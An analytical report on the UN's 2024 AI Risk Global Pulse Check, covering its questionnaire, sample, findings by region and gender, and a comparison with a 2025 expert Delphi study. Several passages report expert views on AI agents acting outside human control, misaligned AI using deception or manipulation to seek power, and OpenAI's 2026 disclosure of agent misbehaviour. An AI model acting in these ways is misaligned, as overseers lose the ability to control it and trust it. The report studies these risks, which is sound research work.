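# The UN's 2024 AI Risk Global Pulse Check: Method, Findings and Use

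## Who ran the survey, whom it asked and what it measured

The AI Risk Global Pulse Check was a United Nations survey of expert opinion on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (OSET) ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 people from 68 countries. Its main question was how worried they were that AI would do substantially more harm in the next 18 months, to November 2025. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned. OSET gathered the answers for a group of outside advisers, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), which published the results that September in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

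### The Advisory Body and its timetable

The Secretary-General formed the Advisory Body in October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Under their terms of reference, a first report was due by the end of 2023 and was to analyse the options for international governance. A second was due by 31 August 2024 and could detail the functions, form and timing of a new international agency. The interim report came out in December 2023 and the final report on 19 September 2024.

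OSET closed the survey late in this work, three days before the members met in Singapore on 28–29 May. *AI Governance Day*, a publication of the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, lists this as their third and final meeting. OSET therefore had very little time to prepare any results for the members to see there. Reporting live from the meeting, co-chair Carme Artigas already listed six conclusions close to the recommendations of the final report.

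OSET housed the small secretariat that supported the Advisory Body, and OSET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, was a member of the Body. The office that chose the invitees and analysed the answers was therefore working for the group that would cite them, though this is no reason to distrust the figures.

The final report describes the survey as part of a horizon-scanning exercise, which collects early signs of coming developments so that policy can prepare for them. IT for Change, an Indian non-governmental organisation that took part, said the purpose was both to understand AI risks globally and to refine the methods for assessing what experts think of them. The report does not mention this second aim, which made the Pulse Check partly a trial run.

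### The questionnaire

Respondents first judged whether technical change in AI, such as the release of new models, would accelerate or decelerate over the next 18 months compared with the last three months. They then judged the same for AI adoption, such as new uses in business and government. They answered both questions on a five-step scale from "substantially decelerate" to "substantially accelerate".

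Respondents next rated their overall concern that existing or new harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). They also reported whether that concern had risen or fallen over the past three months. Then they used the same scale to rate their concern about 14 sample areas of harm.

Four of the 14 areas concern deliberate use of AI by criminals and other non-State actors, by States in armed conflict, by States against individuals, and by companies against their customers. Two concern accidents, either from unintended actions by autonomous AI systems (excluding autonomous weapons) or from unintended interactions among AI systems, such as trading programs that set off a crash. The other eight concern harm to jobs, economic equality, intellectual property, the integrity of public information, accuracy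 in critical fields such as medicine, fair treatment of marginalised groups, human rights, and the environment. OSET based the list on the Advisory Body's vulnerability-based approach, which sorts risks by who or what could be harmed instead of by type of technology.

The areas overlap a good deal. The questionnaire gives mass surveillance by a State as an example of State use against individuals, but it is also a human rights violation. Someone worried about it could rate both areas higher, so the 14 figures do not measure separate worries, and adding them up could count the same worry twice.

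Respondents answered the rest of the questionnaire in free text. They were asked which emerging trends could have the most surprising or significant effect on AI risks, and which groups or systems they particularly feared for. By OSET's count, only 188 of the 348 respondents gave a meaningful answer to the question about groups or systems.

### What a concern rating measures

Nearly all of the survey's findings on harm are based on the 1-to-5 concern rating, which combines into one number how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it would come.

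Experts can give the same rating for different reasons. For example, three experts might each answer 2 for unintended autonomous actions, an area that includes loss of human control over AI agents. One might think such a loss of control very unlikely, another might expect it to happen often but do trivial damage each time, and the third might consider it the gravest danger of all but not expect it before 2030. The published results would show all three as agreeing. High ratings are ambiguous in the same way, since a 5 may mean a near-certain nuisance on a vast scale or a slim chance of disaster.

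Another complication is that the question is about worsening. An expert who believes that biased hiring software already does great damage, and will go on doing exactly as much, should choose 1 if they take the question literally. Probably few people read it that strictly, but nobody can tell how many did.

Other surveys have had the same problem. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The survey asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. They conceded that a scenario might worry people because it seemed especially disastrous, especially likely or both, and that their results could not separate these. But the survey also asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment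 of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. This question fixes the severity, so the answers measure only likelihood.

In a later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured the severity of risks separately from experts' concern about them. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most. The two rankings differed for some risks. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern and twentieth by severity. The rankings are not fully comparable, because the experts judged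 severity only in fields they knew, whereas everyone picked concerns from the whole list. Still, the difference is a reason not to read the Pulse Check's ranking of harms as a ranking by expected damage.

Asking for probabilities also has problems. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers worded the question. A five-step scale was a defensible choice for a two-week poll of people from many disciplines, because it takes seconds to answer and avoids false precision. However, nobody can score the answers afterwards. The 18-month window closed in November 2025, but the survey defined no event or threshold against which to check a rating of 4.

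### Who answered

OSET drew its first list of invitees from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including people who had joined the body's "deep dives", which were expert discussions on single topics. It kept inviting people while the survey was running, particularly from regions that discussions of AI often leave out. It found them through regional networks and snowball sampling, in which early respondents referred others.

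The 348 respondents comprised 191 men, 155 women and 2 non-binary people. OSET sorted them by nationality into the UN's regional groups. The largest group in the sample was the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), with 175 respondents. The survey defines WEOG as western Europe plus Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States. The other 173 respondents were non-WEOG nationals.

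| Region | By nationality | By residence |
|---|---|---|
| WEOG | 175 (50%) | 198 (57%) |
| Africa | 67 (19%) | 58 (17%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 (18%) | 54 (16%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 (9%) | 28 (8%) |
| Eastern Europe | 13 (4%) | 10 (3%) |

The split is even only when respondents are counted by nationality. Thirty-eight nationals of other regions lived in WEOG countries and 15 WEOG nationals lived elsewhere, so the WEOG share rises to 57% when respondents are counted by residence. The better count depends on the purpose. For example, a Kenyan researcher in London may know Nairobi's problems well, but she encounters AI mostly as Londoners do.

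Forty-three respondents held more than one nationality. Thirty-four of them lived in one of their countries of nationality, so OSET counted them under that country. It counted the other nine under whichever of their nationalities was rarer in the sample. That rule tends to make the sample look more diverse, though nine people cannot change the totals much.

In total, 127 respondents (36%) reported technical experience of training or developing AI, and about three quarters reported expertise in the government, politics, law or ethics of AI or other technology. Respondents could report more than one kind of expertise. This mix is roughly what one would expect from the invitation list, because most of the deep dives dealt with fields that AI affects, such as education, children, gender, health and the rule of law, and the people who attend such meetings tend to work on social consequences.

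### Was the sample "strong" and "balanced"?

The Advisory Body's final report calls the 348 respondents a "strong, balanced global sample". The sample is well balanced in one respect, because women made up 45% of both the WEOG nationals and the others. Differences between the regions therefore cannot simply reflect differences between men and women. Technical expertise is less evenly spread, since 83 of the 191 men reported experience of building AI, compared with 44 of the 155 women.

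The sample was geographically lopsided. Half the respondents came from the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), in which the final report counts 29 of the UN's 193 member states. There were 72 US nationals, more than the number of respondents from all of Africa. The 23 states of the Eastern European group had 13 respondents between them, and well over a hundred member states had none.

The larger problem is that the sample was not random. A random sample of 348 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points, but that figure doesn't apply here because there is no defined population of "AI experts" in which each member had a known chance of selection. The percentages describe the people who answered, and how well they describe anyone else depends on who was invited and who didn't respond. Annex E of the final report, which sets out the method, gives neither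 the number of invitations nor a response rate.

Worried people may be more likely to fill in a survey about risk, which could bias the results. Saeri and colleagues name this as a limit of their study, where some experts nominated themselves. Of the 826 people they could track, 163 completed the survey. Grace and colleagues got answers from 15% of those they reached. They kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and looked for signs of bias among those who answered. Annex E does not report a similar check by OSET.

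OSET did report roughly how many people it invited to a companion survey, the AI Opportunity Scan of August 2024. It invited over 1,000, and 121 answered. That survey asked only about possible positive effects of AI, while the Pulse Check asked about harms, so neither shows how respondents would weigh the benefits against the harms.

A smaller gap is that readers cannot tell how many people rated each area, because the charts in Annex E leave out blank and "don't know" responses but are all labelled n = 348. The number could be well below 348 for a specialised area such as interactions among AI systems.

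OSET does not appear to have published the full questionnaire or the individual answers. Annex E gives the wording of the main rated questions and many breakdowns by group, which is more than some official polls offer. But without the individual answers, outsiders cannot reweight the sample, for instance to reduce the American share, or check whether a regional gap remains after controlling for expertise. By contrast, the AI Impacts team posted its full set of questions and registered its analysis in advance, and Saeri and colleagues released their data.

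### "The most comprehensive" exercise of its kind

The United Nations (2024), on its web page *Governing AI for Humanity*, called the Pulse Check "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date". It made a broader claim, without the words "global" and "risks", in its press release of 19 September 2024 announcing the final report. The UN gave no criterion for comprehensiveness in either text and named no other exercise for comparison.

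The claim is false if judged by number of respondents. The AI Impacts survey, published in January 2024, had eight times as many, and 1,345 of them answered its question on concern. But it drew on a much narrower professional group. Everyone in it had published at one of six leading technical venues for AI research, so it included lawyers, officials and campaigners only if they also wrote such papers. A ministry would learn little from it about how human rights lawyers, for example, see AI.

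The UN's Global Risks Perception Survey, run the same year, covered more countries than the Pulse Check (United Nations, 2024). It drew over 1,100 respondents in 136 countries, according to *Inaugural report identifies AI frontier tech as top risks in 2025 2031*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). AI was only one of many risks in that survey, so the two are not quite comparable. In mid-2024, the Pulse Check was plausibly unusual in combining a focus on AI risks with a group of respondents who were half from outside the West and mostly from outside laboratories.

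## What the experts expected and which harms worried them most

According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 74% of respondents expected technical change in AI to accelerate compared with the previous three months, and 89% expected adoption to accelerate. For adoption, 34% chose "substantially accelerate", 55% chose "accelerate", 10% expected the pace to stay the same, and almost nobody expected it to slow.

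Some of the quarter or so of experts who did not expect faster technical change may still have expected steady progress. The question was about pace, so anyone who thought models would keep improving as quickly as in spring 2024 should have answered "remain same". If roughly the same people answered the questions on technical change and adoption, at least one in seven expected adoption to accelerate but not technical change. Those expectations are compatible, since firms and ministries can take years to find uses for existing models.

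Overall, 40% of respondents were very concerned about harm from AI, 31% concerned, 18% somewhat concerned, 9% slightly concerned and 2% not concerned, for a mean of 3.98 out of 5. Half said their concern had risen over the past three months and 48% said it had not changed. The reported change relies on memory because OSET asked the question only once, and people who are worried today may misremember how worried they were in February.

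### The 14 areas of harm

The table gives the ratings for the 14 sample areas. It leaves out the middle answer, "somewhat concerned", which accounts for the rest of each row apart from rounding.

| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Of which very concerned | Slightly or not concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 51% | 6% |
| State use in armed conflict | 75% | 46% | 7% |
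| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 48% | 9% |
| Malicious use by non-State actors | 72% | 42% | 8% |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalized communities | 67% | 38% | 15% |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 33% | 13% |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 37% | 16% |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 29% | 17% |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 32% | 15% |
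| Environmental harms | 55% | 26% | 20% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% | 27% | 20% |
| Harms to labour | 52% | 22% | 22% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% | 16% | 32% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 11% | 35% |

These percentages come from the bar chart in the final report. Paragraph 22 of the report gives the wrong question letters for inequality and discrimination. It also understates the result by saying that "a plurality" of experts were worried about the six leading areas. Roughly two thirds or more of respondents were worried about each of the six, and majorities were worried about 12 of the 14 areas.

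Information integrity, which covers misinformation, disinformation and impersonation, comes first on all three measures. Just over half the respondents gave it the highest rating. The next three areas are close behind, and their order means little, since one percentage point represents only three or four people.

The order in the middle of the table depends on how the answers are summarised. By share, corporate use that harms customers (61%) ranks above inaccurate information in critical fields (58%). By average rating, the two swap places, at about 3.7 each, because more people were very concerned about inaccurate information. Environmental harm and intellectual property swap in the same way. OSET's chart ranks the harms by average rating. Both methods show the same broad pattern, with four areas at the top, two well below the rest and eight in between.

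The experts were more concerned about harm from AI in general than about most single areas. On average, 61% were concerned or very concerned about an area, compared with 71% for harm in general, and only the top four areas exceeded 71%. A person can be very worried about AI because of one or two harms while thinking little of the others, so the headline figure of seven in ten overstates the level of worry about a typical harm.

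In the two areas that worried the fewest experts, AI systems do the damage by acting on their own or on each other. These areas average 40%, compared with 68% for the four areas of deliberate use. Intent doesn't fully explain the gap, because 58% were worried about inaccurate information, such as a wrong diagnosis from a medical AI, and discrimination, which biased hiring software often causes without anyone intending it, ranks fifth. In May 2024 few AI systems that acted on their own or on each other were in use, so respondents had had little chance to see them go wrong. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote that September that some experts expected agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence, to be deployed in 2025.

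### Divided views on autonomous AI

The low rating for unintended autonomous actions, which include loss of human control over AI agents, looks like indifference until one sees the full set of answers. From 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), they were 14%, 18%, 26%, 26% and 16%. The mean is therefore

0.14 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.26 × 3 + 0.26 × 4 + 0.16 × 5 = 3.12.

The mean was almost 3, but only a quarter of respondents chose that answer. About a third had little or no concern, and 42% were concerned or very concerned.

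Unintended autonomous actions divided the respondents more than any other area. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is about 1.3 for this area and about 1.0 for information integrity. Nearly everyone agreed that AI would do more damage to public information, but respondents had no common view on whether it would start to act outside its users' control. Some of this disagreement may be about timing.

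The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that, among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six named agentic systems when asked about emerging trends.

This is a small group. If all 348 respondents rated both areas, about 56 were very concerned about unintended autonomous actions and about 38 about unintended interactions. Together that makes between 56 people, if the two groups overlap completely, and 94, if they don't overlap. One sixth of that is 9 to 16 people, or at most 5% of the sample. More respondents may have had agents in mind without mentioning them, because this was a free-text question. The final report gives no matching figure for less worried respondents, so this detail does not show that worried experts were more alert to agents than anyone else.

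### Whom the experts feared for

Of the 188 people who gave a usable answer to the question about groups or systems at risk, 46 named the global South and 43 named marginalized communities. OSET also singled out children, women, young people, creative workers and people whose jobs could be automated.

OSET tagged each answer with keywords and published those that appeared at least twice as a word cloud. Its roughly forty entries range from "everyone" to coders, migrants and people who treat AI as a companion. The cloud is marked "indicative", which is fair because its categories overlap and its counts are modest. The global South, Africans, sub-Saharan Africans and Latin Americans have separate entries, so the totals depend on how the person tagging sorted an answer such as "women in rural Kenya". Even the most common answer came from a quarter of those who replied and 13% of the whole sample.

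Harm to labour ranked twelfth of the 14 areas, yet workers appear throughout the word cloud, including early-career workers, low-skilled workers, teachers and the informal workforce. Respondents may have expected serious trouble for particular occupations but little harm to the labour market as a whole within 18 months. OSET's example for this area was disruption of labour markets and higher unemployment, which may have led them to think about the whole market.

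### A later panel with a longer horizon

In a 2025 study, Saeri and colleagues asked a different group of experts about many of the same dangers, which allows a comparison. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September. In October and November they saw how the others had answered and why, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

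The panel judged how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures against it. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with AI misalignment, the study's label for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
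| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics among developers or States | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% |

The panel put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 9% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, 8 percentage points lower than without them, which implies 17% without precautions. Misalignment was outside the top five risks by average severity, but its chance of catastrophe was about the same as that of competitive dynamics and higher than that of false information. The panel seems to have thought its outcomes could vary widely, and that some could be very bad.

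The four areas that most worried the Pulse Check's respondents all have a close counterpart in the Delphi panel's top five risks. Armed conflict and malicious use correspond to weapons and cyberattacks, inequality from control of AI corresponds to power centralization, and information integrity corresponds, at least in part, to false information. The other two risks in the top five, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, were not on the Pulse Check's list, so its respondents could not rate them.

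"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and cyber-offence, whether the harm comes from a criminal who exploits them, a misaligned system or a malfunction. A high rating for it is therefore not a high rating for loss of control, in which AI acts against its users' wishes. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study team's own summary, has a narrower category, misalignment, which includes AI that uses manipulation or deception to seek power. Misalignment is the closest match to the Pulse Check's "unintended autonomous actions", which had deceptive agents among its examples.

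The breadth of a category also affects its rank. The Pulse Check put false content, deliberate disinformation and impersonation in one area. The Delphi study divided them among several risks, including false information, disinformation and influence, and loss of a shared sense of reality. When its experts chose their three top concerns, 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 22% picked disinformation and influence and 22% picked loss of a shared sense of reality. Information harms might well have come first in that study too if they had been a single item.

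PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article on the study, gives the corresponding share for misalignment as 18%. This figure is uncertain because the article wrongly names fraud and scams as the panel's leading concern. If it is right, experts chose misalignment more often than the average risk, which 12.5% would pick if each expert chose three out of 24.

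Does this mean that experts came to take autonomous AI more seriously between May 2024 and late 2025? The comparison cannot show that, because too much else differed:

- **Horizon.** The Pulse Check asked about 18 months and the Delphi study about five years. One Delphi expert's case for worrying about misalignment was that by 2030 AI could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on its own. Someone could hold that view and still have had little concern about the period to November 2025.
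- **Question.** Pulse Check respondents rated their concern that harm would grow. Delphi experts estimated how much harm there would be, whether or not it was growing.
- **Panel.** The Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be especially worried about their own subject. The study was also less global. Of the 211 experts whose region it reports, five came from Africa or Latin America, compared with 97 of the Pulse Check's 348 respondents.

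The Delphi figures have limits too. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than $100 billion in losses, so the 17% chance of catastrophe from misalignment includes outcomes much less severe than an AI takeover. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. Their own panel remained divided, and disagreed more about misalignment than about risks with a record of past cases, such as cybercrime. Experts in both surveys were unusually split over what AI might do on its own.

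Two harms in the lower half of the Pulse Check's ranking look more serious in the later study. The panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe, and inequality and unemployment 11%, even with practical precautions in place. Only three other risks stayed above 10%. The longer horizon could explain much of this, since data centres and job losses cause harm gradually. The environmental figure also comes from the smallest group in the study, the 34 experts who reported knowledge of the subject.

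### What had happened by November 2025

The last rounds of the Delphi study coincided with the end of the Pulse Check's 18-month window, so the experts' written comments give some idea of which harms specialists thought had already begun.

PPC Land reports that they cited AI-assisted disinformation in the war between Russia and Ukraine and foreign influence operations against elections. These examples support the Pulse Check's respondents to the extent that their leading worry was about something real. But they do not show that the damage became substantially worse between May 2024 and November 2025, which is what the respondents were asked about. Showing that would require a consistent measure of the damage at both dates. A rising count of reported incidents would not be enough, because reporting tends to increase as more people pay attention.

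The evidence on autonomous AI was thinner, and the specialists disagreed about what it meant. Saeri and colleagues reproduce a summary of comments on misalignment that they showed the panel. One view was that AI systems' capacity for deception was already "well demonstrated" and that few developers had adopted suitable controls. Others replied that AI has no real goals of its own, and that any harm comes from the human values built into it. One expert doubted that any system was yet advanced enough to form its own goals, except perhaps in private testing.

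The forecasts of acceleration are hard to check because OSET did not say how to measure the pace of technical change or adoption, and its baseline was only three months in early 2024. A few big model releases in those months, or none, could determine whether the next year and a half counted as faster.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its AI agents misbehaved. These came after the window closed, so they do not show that the low rating for unintended autonomous actions was wrong. They are more relevant to the Delphi panel's estimates, which run to 2030.

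## How answers differed by region, gender and technical expertise

Women were more concerned than men about all 14 areas of harm. Respondents from outside the West (non-WEOG nationals) were more concerned than WEOG nationals about 12 of them. Whether respondents had trained or developed AI made much less difference than gender.

The table gives the average concern ratings that the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published in Annex E. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the averages shown. The last row is calculated from the others and does not appear in the annex.

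| Area of harm | WEOG | Non-WEOG | Gap | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 4.28 | 4.13 | −0.15 | 4.02 | 4.43 | 0.41 |
| State use in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 | 0.17 | 4.05 | 4.20 | 0.15 |
| Inequality from control of AI | 4.06 | 4.14 | 0.08 | 3.95 | 4.28 | 0.33 |
| Malicious use by non-State actors | 4.00 | 4.05 | 0.05 | 4.01 | 4.06 | 0.05 |
| Discrimination | 3.79 | 3.98 | 0.20 | 3.61 | 4.21 | 0.60 |
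| State use that harms individuals | 3.80 | 3.85 | 0.05 | 3.70 | 3.98 | 0.29 |
| Human rights violations | 3.70 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 3.49 | 4.12 | 0.63 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 3.53 | 3.88 | 0.35 | 3.50 | 3.97 | 0.47 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 3.54 | 3.83 | 0.29 | 3.48 | 3.92 | 0.44 |
| Intellectual property | 3.49 | 3.62 | 0.13 | 3.43 | 3.72 | 0.29 |
| Environmental harms | 3.51 | 3.57 | 0.06 | 3.29 | 3.83 | 0.54 |
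| Harms to labour | 3.36 | 3.54 | 0.18 | 3.37 | 3.53 | 0.16 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 2.95 | 3.28 | 0.34 | 3.01 | 3.26 | 0.25 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 | −0.06 | 2.88 | 3.16 | 0.29 |
| Average of the 14 areas | 3.65 | 3.78 | 0.13 | 3.56 | 3.91 | 0.35 |

### Region

Non-WEOG nationals stood out most in their concern about inaccurate information in critical fields and about unintended autonomous actions. They were less concerned than WEOG nationals about information integrity, which they ranked third, behind armed conflict and inequality. WEOG nationals ranked it first by a clear margin.

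The two-way split hides large differences among the non-WEOG regions. The next table leaves out Eastern Europe, whose 13 respondents averaged 4.00 for overall concern. In a group that small, one person changing their answer from 1 to 5 would raise the average by about 0.3.

| | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean | Asia-Pacific | WEOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 67 | 30 | 63 | 175 |
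| **Overall concern** | 4.26 | 4.07 | 3.79 | 3.93 |
| Information integrity | 4.23 | 4.03 | 4.13 | 4.28 |
| State use in armed conflict | 4.45 | 4.43 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Human rights violations | 4.08 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Inaccurate information | 4.03 | 3.71 | 3.87 | 3.53 |
| Environmental harms | 3.87 | 3.62 | 3.23 | 3.51 |
| Harms to labour | 3.58 | 3.96 | 3.37 | 3.36 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.31 | 2.95 |
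| Average of the 14 areas | 3.93 | 3.84 | 3.65 | 3.65 |

Overall concern was highest in Africa, where 58% of respondents were very concerned, compared with 40% of the whole sample. It was lowest in Asia-Pacific, with WEOG in between. Asia-Pacific and WEOG nationals had the same average level of concern across the 14 areas, though Asia-Pacific respondents were less concerned about human rights and the environment. The extra concern outside WEOG came largely from Africa and Latin America, so it is mostly wrong to conclude from the survey that the global South is more worried than the West.

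The two areas with the largest WEOG/non-WEOG gaps, inaccurate information and autonomous actions, are exceptions. Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific all scored above WEOG on both, and the three regions' averages on autonomous actions were almost identical. People outside WEOG may worry more about inaccurate information because, for example, a medical system trained mainly on patients in rich countries may make more mistakes elsewhere. It is harder to see why they would worry more about losing control of AI agents, and Annex E offers no explanation.

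These regional averages combine very different countries. Indian and Chinese nationals made up 30 of the 63 Asia-Pacific respondents, and US nationals made up about two fifths of those in WEOG. The largest gap with WEOG in any single area was 0.60 points, between WEOG and Latin America and the Caribbean on harms to labour, but the latter region had only 30 respondents.

Forecasts also differed by region. Among non-WEOG nationals, 41% expected AI adoption to accelerate substantially, compared with 28% of WEOG nationals. The figure was highest for non-WEOG men, at 47%. Perhaps non-WEOG nationals expected their countries to catch up, since the question was about the pace of adoption, not its level.

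### Gender

The average gender gap was about two and a half times the average gap between WEOG and non-WEOG respondents, and larger than the average gap of 0.28 between Africa and WEOG. The gender gap was widest on human rights violations, discrimination and the environment. Women ranked discrimination third among the 14 areas, while men ranked it sixth.

Women's overall concern averaged about 4.14 and men's about 3.85, based on the averages for smaller groups in Annex E. This gap was wider among WEOG nationals than among others, according to the annex. Women were also more likely than men to say their concern had risen in the previous three months.

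Men and women gave nearly the same ratings to malicious use by criminals and terrorists, but differed by more than half a point on three other areas. This suggests that the gender gap isn't only due to women using the upper end of the scale more freely, which should have produced a similar gap in every area.

A survey of roughly 3,000 Canadians and Americans also found that women see AI as riskier than men do, especially when its economic effects are uncertain. Northeastern Global News, a university news site, reports that the survey's researchers think this is because women are more averse to risk in general and more exposed to harms such as bias, widening inequality and job displacement.

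The Pulse Check results only partly support the idea that exposure to harm explains the gender gaps. The gaps on discrimination and information integrity are large, and women are often the targets of discrimination and sexualised deepfakes. But the gap on harms to labour is one of the smallest, even though the final report says that women may face a higher risk of losing their jobs to AI in some sectors.

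*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), a study of 139 students, found no gender difference in explicit awareness of AI risks, though men scored higher on some of them, including privacy and data security (4.19 against 3.77). This doesn't contradict the Pulse Check, because someone can be well aware of a risk without expecting it to get much worse. But it makes it less likely that women were more concerned because they knew of more risks.

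Because of the gender gap, the share of women on a panel affects its results. Women made up 26% of the panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed in 2025, compared with 45% of the Pulse Check's respondents. If only 26% of the Pulse Check's respondents had been women, its average rating would have been about 0.07 lower across the 14 areas and 0.12 lower on human rights. These differences are too small to change the broad ranking, but they could make neighbouring areas swap places.

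### Could the gaps be due to chance?

If a survey picks two groups at random from people who hold the same views, the averages will still differ a little by luck. The standard error of a difference measures how large such accidental gaps typically are. When both groups have about the same spread of answers, it is

standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups.

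OSET published no standard errors, but readers can estimate them from its charts. On human rights, the shares of answers from 1 to 5 were 3%, 13%, 23%, 24% and 37%, which gives a standard deviation of 1.16. With 191 men and 155 women, the standard error of the gender gap is 1.16 × √(1/191 + 1/155), or about 0.125. The gap of 0.63 is therefore about five standard errors.

| Gap | Size | Standard deviation | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
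|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, women above men | 0.63 | 1.16 | 0.125 | 5.0 |
| Inaccurate information, non-WEOG above WEOG | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.120 | 2.9 |
| Autonomous actions, non-WEOG above WEOG | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.137 | 2.5 |
| Information integrity, WEOG above non-WEOG | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 1.4 |

For a single comparison, researchers usually treat a gap of more than about two standard errors as evidence of a real difference, because chance alone produces a gap that large only about 5% of the time. That test is too lenient for 14 comparisons. If the 14 areas were independent, the probability of at least one such gap arising by chance would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The areas overlap, so the true probability is probably lower, but still well above 5%.

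A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 14 comparisons, a gap must be at least about 2.9 standard errors to be significant. The gender gap on human rights is well above that level, the regional gap on inaccurate information is about equal to it, and the regional gap on autonomous actions is below it. WEOG's greater concern about information integrity would not be significant even without the correction.

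Six of the gender gaps meet the stricter threshold, even if answers in every area were as spread out as those on autonomous actions, which divided respondents the most. These are the gaps on human rights, discrimination, the environment, inaccurate information, corporate use and information integrity. Women were more concerned in all 14 areas, but this consistency adds less evidence than it seems to, because someone worried about AI in general will tend to rate their concern higher in every area.

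These estimates are rough because the formula assumes random sampling and independent answers, and the Pulse Check had neither. Respondents referred others, who may well have shared their views, so the 348 answers could contain only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. If the effective sample were half as large, the human rights gap would still be convincing at about 3.5 standard errors, but the gap on inaccurate information would shrink to about two and would no longer be convincing.

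### Technical expertise

The 127 respondents who reported technical experience of training or developing AI rated their overall concern at 3.95 on average, compared with 4.00 for the other 221. They were less concerned about most of the 14 areas, by 0.12 points on average. The biggest difference, about 0.3 points, was on environmental harms. Concern about unintended autonomous actions was similar in both groups, differing by only about 0.08 points.

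Gender probably explains part of this small gap between technical respondents and others. Men made up 65% of the technical group but 49% of the others, and men were less concerned on average. That difference alone would lower the technical group's overall concern by about 0.05 points, which is the entire observed gap. It would also account for about half of the 0.12-point gap across the 14 areas.

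The reverse doesn't hold, because women were more concerned whether or not they had technical experience:

| Overall concern | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained or developed AI | 3.89 | 4.07 | 0.18 |
| Has not | 3.82 | 4.17 | 0.35 |

The gender gap looks smaller among people with technical experience, but that group includes only 44 women. The difference between the two gaps is less than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

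In the technical group, 71% expected technical progress to accelerate, compared with 76% of the others. More of the technical group expected adoption to accelerate, at 94% compared with 87% of the others. These differences are modest too, and the technical category is broad, since someone who once trained a small model for a thesis could report the same experience as an engineer at a leading AI company.

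Overall concern varied little by age. The average ranged from 3.89 among people in their forties to 4.07 among those in their thirties, with no trend from young to old.

### Which explanations the balanced sample rules out

Annex E says that because the sample was evenly split, analysis by gender or region is "not immediately contaminated by the other variable". This is correct for the two-way regional split, because women made up the same share of both groups. The distortion is slight even among the smaller regions. Women made up 53% of respondents from Latin America and the Caribbean and 41% of those from Asia-Pacific, a difference that would account for a gap of only about 0.04 points.

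But the balance rules out only that distortion, and profession is a more serious problem, especially for the gender gap. More of the women than the men reported expertise in governance, policy, law or ethics, and a human rights lawyer of either sex is likely to rate human rights violations highly. One of the deep dives that contributed to the invitation list was on gender. If many of the women were invited through it, their concern about discrimination would partly reflect their speciality. Annex E separates gender from technical experience for overall concern, but does not separate gender from legal or ethical expertise for any area.

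Profession may also affect the regional gaps. A third of WEOG nationals worked in the private sector, compared with a quarter of other respondents, who more often worked in universities or government.

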